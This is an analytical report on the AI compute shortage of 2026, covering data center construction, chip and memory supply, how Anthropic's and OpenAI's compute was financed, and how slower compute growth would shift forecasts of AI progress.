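Data centers can be built quickly if there are enough workers. At the peak of construction, about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects factories in Asia to assemble more of each data center, including whole rows of servers with their wiring and cooling.

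Installation takes time too. Some cloud companies need six months to get new GPUs working, which is a tenth of a chip's life if it lasts five years. Patel estimates that technicians have to remove about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips. Some only need plugging back in, but others have to go back to the manufacturer.

Data center delays have already affected the labs. In mid-November, the chief executive of Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, said delays in data center contracts had put its first capacity for OpenAI behind schedule (新浪财经, 2026). Cerebras may prefer to blame data centers rather than its own product, but if the explanation is right, faster chip production would not have helped OpenAI.

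TechRadar reported that Microsoft told investors its spending would increase when delayed capacity from other companies came online. These delays are therefore a likelier reason than caution for Microsoft's low capital expenditure in the September quarter.

*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that by September the two companies were looking for data centers of only 20 to 30 MW because they needed capacity immediately, while they waited for their gigawatt projects. That month OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT Pro plan because it could not meet demand for its Astra model.

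A 25 MW site has room for about 166 racks of GB200 chips, equivalent to 30,000 H100s. A lab would need about ten such sites to match Colossus 1 and 40 to reach a gigawatt. Small sites are better suited to serving customers than to training, because a single rack can hold and run a complete copy of many of the models being served, while the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly.

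A small building can also use an existing power connection that is too small for a gigawatt campus, but it still needs chips. Total computing capacity rises if the lab installs chips that would otherwise have sat in storage. If the lab outbids another company for the chips, its own shortage eases while the other company's gets worse. The search for small sites is therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked powered buildings in 2026, but not that there were spare chips worldwide.

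### What could ease in 2027 and 2028

The factory dates below come from TSMC's October call and Patel's March interview. The dates for power equipment are based on the IEA's delivery times, counted from an order placed in late 2026.

| Item | New supply | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm processors | New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| 3 nm processors | Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
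| 3 nm processors | Another new factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| 3 nm processors | Second factory in Japan | 2028 |
| Memory | First large new factories | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Transformers | Orders placed in late 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Gas turbines | Orders placed in late 2026 | About 2031 |

The supply of processors should improve during 2027. The first Tainan factory will probably help most, because chips from Arizona still have to be made, packaged and installed, and few will be in use before 2028. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. It expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027, which will help AI companies indirectly, because Apple leaves more 3 nm capacity for AI as it moves its phone chips to 2 nm.

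Memory will probably limit how much of this improvement reaches the labs. If large new memory factories open in late 2027 at the earliest, manufacturers will have to make the memory for most of that year's additional AI chips in existing factories. Some labs could still get relief in 2027 from delayed data centers that open that year, small sites and extra packaging capacity. The shortage of finished chips is more likely to ease substantially in 2028, when the new memory factories and two more 3 nm factories should be producing.

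Even then, companies that have not reserved memory may have to wait, since SK hynix has already committed most of its output through 2029. Manufacturers may also build less than their customers want. *The IEA Weighs in* predicts that suppliers of memory and power equipment will expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Memory makers have a strong reason to expand when one of them earns a gross margin of 86%, which Wei said he envied, but they also remember their losses in 2023.

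TSMC's schedule depends on equipment that is already in tight supply, and a few machines arriving late could delay a whole factory. Even if the factories open on time, the shortage could continue, because TSMC's customers were still increasing their requests in October. Financing is another risk, particularly for data centers that depend on loans.

Companies need to have already ordered most of the power equipment for data centers due in 2028. By March, Google had put down deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. A developer that waited until the end of 2026 to order a large turbine would need another source of electricity for about three years after its building opened.

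## Whether money will run out before hardware does

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. It based this on the nearly $50 billion that lenders had provided for Anthropic's chips and data centers. By December, lenders had become more cautious and OpenAI was having trouble raising money, but Anthropic had just completed a record stock listing.

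### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic did not have to buy the chips itself. Outside investors paid for them, and Anthropic pays rent. The deal works in four steps:

1. Investors led by Apollo's funds agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. The company buys racks of Google's TPUs, with a total capacity of more than 1 GW. It borrows in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.
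3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and the company uses the rent to repay the loans with interest.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom covers the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

The borrowing company has only one lease and one set of racks, so lenders only have to judge those. Borrowing in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment that secures it.

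| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The B loan shows that some investors would lend against Anthropic's rent and the racks without a guarantee if they earned 8.5%, but it made up only 13% of the debt.

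The 2.75-percentage-point interest gap between A2 and B overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders. Suppose Anthropic defaults while the company still owes all $34.5 billion, and the racks sell for $31 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders recover their full $30 billion, so Broadcom pays nothing. The B lenders get the remaining $1 billion and lose $3.5 billion. Part of their higher interest compensates them for this risk, which they would face even without Broadcom's promise.

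A loan with the same repayment priority as A2 but no support from Broadcom would probably carry an interest rate between 5.75% and 8.5%. Broadcom's promise therefore probably saves at most $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion.

Higher interest rates would not raise Anthropic's rent much, because most of the rent repays the cost of the chips. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal annual payments costs about $8.2 billion a year at 6% interest and $9.1 billion at 10%, an increase of 11%. A fast-growing lab could probably afford that, but it would be in much more trouble if lenders refused to lend at all.

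### The cost of a gigawatt

Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic, with 1.43 GW of power for computers. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply their capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the debt carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging partly for the risk of construction delays.

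The debt works out to $10.6 billion per gigawatt for buildings and up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt for chips, since the chip loan covers slightly more than 1 GW. The total of about $45 billion is close to Jensen Huang's estimate of as much as $50 billion. The true cost is somewhat higher because these figures include only debt. For example, an Apollo business also invested $800 million in the company that buys the chips, according to Wallstreetcn's June report.

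A second chip deal, in October, cost more. *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reported a price of about $60 billion for roughly 1.5 GW of TPUs, or $40 billion per gigawatt. The final amount, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, was $63 billion including networking equipment, or $42 billion per gigawatt. Buildings add $10.6 billion per gigawatt, for a total of nearly $53 billion per gigawatt.

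Chips make up roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity, and they wear out or become outdated long before the buildings do. A lab that wants to keep a gigawatt up to date will need to finance most of that cost again every five or six years.

Epoch AI considers Anthropic a good test of willingness to lend because much of the financing came together in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped. But Wallstreetcn did not report the chip loan, about 70% of the total, as complete until June. By then Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders. Lenders may have settled the main terms earlier, but they had seen much of the growth before they closed the deal. This makes the case weaker evidence that they would lend as much to an unproven lab.

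### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $517 billion to about $900 billion in two months, mostly because people were counting different things.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 6 | Up to $517 billion | Deals announced over 11 months, added up by reporters |
| Late October | $750 billion to $800 billion | Contracts in the first prospectus, added up by outsiders |
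| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

The Information based the September figure on public statements and earlier reporting, as Parekh explains. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, described many of the contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the totals blank, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. The first official total appeared a week later in an amended filing, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines in detail.

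Some of the increase was real. The SpaceX contract was listed at up to $45 billion in the September count and up to $120.5 billion in the prospectus. Anthropic's own total also includes leases that have not started yet. That total may still be incomplete, because Anthropic left another $125 billion to $150 billion of planned TPU purchases out of its table of obligations.

Anthropic's compute payments stretch over almost 20 years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

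Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover the first year's payments almost twice. They totaled $131.9 billion at the end of September, and the company could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Revenue should cover most of the first year's payments too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue over the following four quarters would total $193.6 billion if it kept growing 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, and $81.7 billion if its growth rate kept falling as steeply as it did that quarter. In the lower case, Anthropic would have $11 billion left for other expenses after paying $70.7 billion. Those expenses ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a non-cash charge for donations. At that rate, Anthropic would be about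 $12 billion short, which is less than a tenth of its savings.

Costs in the following years will be harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur about $381 billion in costs between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, it spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. To keep that share, it would need about $202 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in less than nine months if revenue kept growing at the third quarter's pace.

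The $10.8 billion that Anthropic's customers had committed by June would cover only about 15% of its payments for the year to September 2027. So far, Anthropic has benefited from customers' freedom to change their spending. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. This makes a disaster less likely, but the 10th percentile is very hard to estimate for a company whose sales grew about twelvefold in a year.

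Anthropic's caution also costs it money, because it has to rent compute at short notice when demand exceeds its plan. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute this way, at prices it described as significantly higher than those of its long-term contracts. Its compute costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The loss included the $2.0 billion donation charge, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

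### OpenAI's larger plan and weaker finances

OpenAI is still private and hasn't published a total for its contracts. The $750 billion that people often compare with Anthropic's commitments is OpenAI's forecast of compute spending through 2030, which includes spending it hasn't yet committed to. The closest comparison is with the $451.6 billion that Anthropic has committed over a similar period, rather than the full $900.9 billion.

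In its July presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $278 billion more than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expected a shortfall of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure was about 80% above its earlier forecast, which must have been around $25 billion.

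A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If this is all cash, OpenAI can easily pay for 2027. Subtracting the two years' cash use from the July total leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. On that plan, the company's money would last into 2029 even if it raised nothing more.

But the plan depends on revenue growing rapidly, and OpenAI's had been flat for two months. If the company spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and a total of $750 billion by the end of 2030, it will spend an average of $175 billion a year from 2027. At that rate, if annual revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would need at least another $125 billion a year, and its $130 billion would last about 12 months. In practice, it would cut its plans long before the money ran out.

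OpenAI was also finding it harder to raise money. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had promised about $11 billion. According to Forlini, the company was struggling to reach even the lower target in December, although it had also reduced the valuation it was asking for. These reports are hard to reconcile with Altman's statement in November that investor demand had been far too high.

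Shareholders had not turned against AI labs in general. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, breaking SpaceX's $75 billion record from June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By December 4, its shares were 45% above the listing price. Investors probably preferred Anthropic partly because it was much closer to making a profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion at OpenAI, 24 times Anthropic's.

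### Why lenders became more cautious

Anthropic's second chip deal, called Project North Star, nearly fell apart in October. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some banks considered leaving because they thought the interest was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the final weekend negotiating with them and persuaded them to stay by agreeing to higher rates and stronger protection against losses.

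The deal includes about $42 billion of bank loans with Broadcom's support and about $18 billion of riskier debt without it. Blackstone is providing half of the riskier debt, and Chang reports that Anthropic offered it a total return of more than 10%. Investors had accepted 8.5% on the unsupported part of the first deal. This time they wanted a higher return for the risk, but they also provided four times as much unsupported debt.

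The banks still have to find buyers for some of these loans. They plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds as early as the first quarter of 2027, after the chips start arriving. If interest rates have risen sharply by then, they may have to sell at a loss or keep the loans, which would leave them less room to lend to other projects.

Many banks were already holding AI debt that they had hoped to sell. Companies had reportedly raised more than $455 billion of AI-related financing during the year. Morgan Stanley struggled to find buyers for just $300 million of bonds for a data center in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield. Lambda, one of the smaller cloud companies that Anthropic has hired, operates the site. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to its lending limit for technology, media and telecom companies.

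Elon Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He expected mass failures among the smaller cloud companies. His company SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and would benefit if these competitors failed, but Lambda's trouble selling bonds supports part of his claim.

Analysts at Bank of America were more optimistic. They thought money remained plentiful for companies with strong credit ratings and for projects guaranteed by a supplier. Ma lists several large companies raising money that autumn, including SpaceX, with $40 billion of debt, and Microsoft, with $25 billion.

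Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares and said it would be prudent to do so before other companies absorbed the available capital. If many firms think this way, they will raise money before they need it and make capital scarcer for everyone else, much as duplicate chip orders make factories look fuller than they are.

Guarantees may also become harder to get. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of chips for frontier labs by the end of 2028. The first two deals cover roughly 2.5 GW and include $72 billion of debt with Broadcom's support, or about $29 billion per gigawatt. At the same rate, 20 GW would require about $580 billion of supported debt. Broadcom's risk would be smaller than that, since labs would have repaid some of the debt and the chips would still be worth something. Even so, guarantees on that scale could make lenders doubt Broadcom's own creditworthiness,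 as the capital view predicts.

In the long term, AI may not earn enough to repay the loans. The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but expects AI to bring in no more than $3.6 trillion. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and some of these investments may pay off later. Still, lenders could demand higher rates even if they doubt Gartner's exact numbers.

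### Which commitments a lab can shrink or delay

Anthropic's contracts differ greatly in how easily it can leave them.

| Supplier | Amount | What happens if Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | It must pay the full minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | It must pay the full minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through mid-2033 | It can cancel only capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
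| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the total. Apart from undelivered capacity at Microsoft, Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem.

The SpaceX contracts are much more flexible, though less so than in May. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic left both agreements as soon as possible, it would pay less than $19 billion from December onward.

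This flexibility is probably expensive. Anthropic hasn't named the supplier of its costly short-term compute, but the $5.0 billion it spent is almost exactly what SpaceX earned from its largest customer that quarter. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short term.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry a termination right that someone can already use or depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can get financing or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure its facility lease. These terms protect Anthropic from paying for data centers that never open, but it would still lose the compute. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so the terms would do little to reduce Anthropic's bills before then.

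Anthropic can also delay some of its chip rent, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that interest is normally 9% and is added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, a billion dollars of delayed rent would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period", so delaying rent costs most when Anthropic is in trouble.

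Some of the other money available to Anthropic could disappear in a downturn. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. If customers left, Anthropic could miss those targets just when it needed the money. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, which it will release in stages as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones.

Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's program for leasing dedicated data centers, gives the company better flexibility because it can secure buildings early and wait to order chips until it knows more about its needs. Buildings make up only about a fifth to a quarter of the cost of a gigawatt, so Anthropic can delay committing to most of the expense. But chips may be hard to get when it wants them if memory remains scarce.

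OpenAI's Ohio lease protects it better against construction delays than against weak demand, because it must keep paying for finished buildings. OpenAI can most easily reduce the part of its $750 billion plan that it hasn't yet signed contracts for, but nobody outside the company knows how large that part is.

### Whether the August conclusion still holds

Epoch AI's conclusion still seems right for Anthropic through 2027. The company has more than enough cash for its payments, and after August it attracted the largest chip loan so far and a record amount from shareholders. The conclusion is less secure for OpenAI, which has enough cash for 2027 but needs growth or new investors to carry out its later plans. Some of the smaller cloud companies may already be limited by money.

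The labs rent computing capacity from these companies, so the companies' problems can affect them too. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that if its suppliers' financing became scarce or more expensive, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A lab with plenty of cash could therefore run short of compute because its supplier couldn't get a loan.

For the industry as a whole, hardware will probably remain a tighter limit than money until about 2028. Memory is so scarce that if one cloud company can't pay for its chips, another buyer will probably take them. Money would limit the total supply only if enough buyers dropped out to leave factories with unsold chips or memory.

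That could happen in 2028, when new memory factories should allow the industry to make many more chips. Buyers would then need larger loans, just as Anthropic's annual payments rise well above $70 billion and OpenAI plans much higher spending. The $21 billion bond sale planned for early 2027 will be an early test. If investors buy the bonds at close to full price, banks will be able to lend more for the next round of chips. If investors refuse even with Broadcom's support, financing could become the main limit before 2028.

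## What slower compute growth would do to scaling timelines

A compute shortage, slower compute growth and slower model improvement can each happen without the others, though articles about the shortage often treat them as the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI ran short in 2026 while their compute was growing about as fast as in earlier years. A lab with plenty of chips can also be slow to release a model. Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, noted that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks, which he blamed on regulation and worries about safety.

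The growth rate of compute matters much more than the shortage for forecasting AI progress. That rate will probably start falling around 2028, because the largest labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely.

### A shortage without a slowdown

Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW of power by the end of 2026. OpenAI's power would roughly triple, and Anthropic's would almost quadruple from 1.4 GW a year earlier, a figure that comes from an internal OpenAI estimate. With newer chips, another tripling of OpenAI's power would again increase its computing capacity about fourfold.

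Anthropic's compute spending has grown about as fast since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The record for computing capacity at a single data center site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

So the labs rationed their services because demand grew even faster than their compute. It would have been a mistake to lower a forecast of Anthropic's compute because of Claude's usage limits in March.

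### How long the largest labs can outgrow the industry

A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the lab's share of the total rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In theory, they could expand into the other 80% to 85%.

Epoch AI gives a simple example. Suppose the two labs have 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

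share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

They reach 40% in about two and a half years and a little over 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. That limit comes sooner if other frontier labs are also growing quickly.

The two labs may also reach the limit of growing by taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity sooner, because the industry's growth has slowed. World capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year covered by Epoch AI's November estimate. If that rate continued and the two labs still quadrupled their compute each year, their combined share would reach 40% in 1.6 years and 80% in 3.2.

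In practice the labs would hit a limit earlier, because Google, Meta and others need chips for themselves. If the labs can get at most half of the world's compute, they will reach that ceiling 3.2 years after the end of 2025 if the total triples each year, or 2.1 years after if it grows 2.6-fold each year. That puts the date between early 2028 and early 2029.

From then on, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to grow fourfold. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on chips and data centers would have to triple every year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

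But compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. If the world's total had just tripled in a year, it would still grow by 87% the next year and 60% the year after, because each year's chips are better. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall".

Dylan Patel's forecasts show when the slowdown might arrive. He expects the world to add 50 GW of AI capacity in 2027, about 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will take 40% to 50% of the new capacity in 2027. The table starts with 11 GW for the two labs at the end of 2026 and assumes they take 45% of the additions in 2027 and half in later years. The last column adds a third for better chips, as in OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025.

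| Year | New capacity worldwide | Two labs' total at year end | Growth in power | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 GW | 34 GW | 3.0x | 4.1x |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 69 GW | 2.0x | 2.7x |
| 2029 | 95 GW | 116 GW | 1.7x | 2.3x |

Patel thinks the labs could take 70% to 80% of new capacity in 2028 if they paid at least twice today's prices. If they took 75% in both 2028 and 2029, their compute would grow 3.4-fold in the first year and 2.4-fold in the second, delaying the slowdown by about a year.

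OpenAI's targets imply an earlier and sharper slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its compute will grow about 3.4-fold a year until then. To reach its target of 30 GW by the end of 2030, it would then need to increase power by only 36% a year, or compute by about 80% a year.

OpenAI's spending plan leads to a similar estimate. If the company spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and $750 billion in total through 2030, its spending will grow by about 57% a year. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, the amount of compute it buys will roughly double annually. OpenAI has raised its targets before and may do so again, but its flat revenue in the autumn makes that less certain.

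### What the growth rate does to dates

The number of years a tenfold increase takes is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The last column of the table shows how much time a lab gains by doubling the share of its compute used for training.

| Growth in compute per year | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold | Growth offset by doubling the training share |
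|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 2.5x | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 9 months |
| 2x | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 12 months |

If compute growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year, a tenfold increase takes only about five months longer. If growth slows to twofold, the same increase takes 20 months longer. These delays double for a hundredfold increase, so forecasts of distant milestones are much more sensitive to the growth rate than forecasts for the next year or two.

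A lab could make up for some of the lost growth by using more of its compute for training. Doubling the share used for training raises training compute as much as half a year of growth would if total compute grows fourfold a year, or a full year of growth if it only doubles each year. But a lab can double that share only a few times before it runs out of other uses to cut.

Labs seem to have plenty of room for such a change. Patel estimates that they use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. He says Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months. That is under about 33 megawatt-years, less than 2% of what a 2 GW fleet provides in a year.

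Labs have technical reasons for keeping these runs small. Patel says it is hard to coordinate chips at several sites, and that more practice attempts during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) don't always make a model better. Labs also need experiments to learn what is worth training at scale. If a lab doubled the share of its compute used for training by cutting experiments, its next model would be larger, but the lab might have fewer new ideas to put into it.

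### Customers or research

A lab can also free up compute for research by serving fewer customers, but it gives up a lot of revenue for little extra time. Suppose a lab has 10 GW, with 6 GW for research and training and 4 GW for customers. Moving 1 GW from customers to research increases its research compute by 17%, equal to about six weeks of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. At Patel's figure of up to $50 million of revenue per megawatt, the lab gives up as much as $50 billion a year.

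That money could have rented another 3 to 5 GW of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. A lab that can still get more chips should therefore serve its customers and spend the profit on research compute. If it can't rent more chips, extra revenue helps its researchers much less, and moving chips from customers to research becomes more attractive.

Patel expects labs to use a shrinking share of their compute for inference, which he admits is an unusual view. He thinks that as each megawatt earns more, labs will need fewer megawatts to pay their bills and will put the rest into building better models. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that shareholders might not accept this once the labs went public, because they would see how much revenue each gigawatt of research compute could have earned.

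The evidence for the shift is suggestive. Dylan Patel points out that Anthropic was adding more compute each month while its monthly revenue gains had leveled off, and concludes that more of the new compute was going to research. Lower prices or less efficient use of the chips could also explain this. But Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 support his conclusion, because research and development made up about 80% of its compute and research spending, well above his general estimate of 60%.

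In an earlier interview, Patel had estimated that Anthropic would need another 4 GW for inference to support its growing revenue, even if its research fleet stayed the same size. But Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion on serving tokens in the first half of the year, enough to rent about half a gigawatt at his price of $10 billion per gigawatt per year. Higher revenue per chip left far more of Anthropic's compute for research than he had expected.

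Inference and research are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers now use many AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

This was probably a small part of OpenAI's compute. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 a day for 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million, a little over 1% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The average is probably higher than the median because of the heaviest users. In October Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about every month. Seven more doublings would take the $600 million past the whole compute budget, so either this growth will slow soon or agents will start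 to compete with experiments for chips.

### Forecasts of AI progress with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most direct forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress with the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. An agent with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

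Their model has two parts. An agent's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms used to train it. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find over time. If training and experimental compute grow at the same steady rate, the result is:

growth in time horizon = a × (1 + b) × growth in compute

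Here, a is how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and b is how strongly algorithms respond to experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They take b, about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. The equation uses logarithmic growth rates, so if a lab's compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, the rate halves and its models' time horizon will take 14 months to double instead of seven.

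To check the first part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are also not much evidence.

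They then used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own compute spending, in which growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, agents reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents must succeed 80% of the time rather than half, the delay grows from four years to seven. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

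Whitfill and colleagues also modeled algorithmic progress as depending partly on the number of human researchers. Under that assumption, halving compute growth slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%. When they allowed for the leveling off among larger models, the delays became much longer, with a one-week time horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

The forecast depends most on the assumption that compute is what limits research on algorithms. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. It also means that algorithms improve more slowly whenever compute grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year, meaning that the compute a lab needs for the same result falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Their 95% range is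 very wide, from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

If algorithms instead keep improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of how much compute the labs have, the slowdown has a much smaller effect, as the table shows.

| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time if algorithms slow with compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3x | 8.8 months | 7.9 months |
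| 2.5x | 10.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 2x | 14 months | 9.5 months |

The actual outcome probably falls between the two columns. Better ideas can make experiments more informative, but researchers still have to test many of those ideas on large models.

### Whether research compute limits AI-driven research

If AI agents can do most of the work of human researchers, a lab could soon have the equivalent of many more researchers. How much this speeds up progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well they can from the past behavior of AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

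The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labor can largely make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, compute limits what the labor can achieve. Suppose labor and compute are equally important at the start and a lab gets 100 times as much research labor with no more compute. Its research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5.

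Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the labs used more compute per employee. If raw computing capacity is what matters for research, the labs replaced labor with compute quite easily, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, and those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

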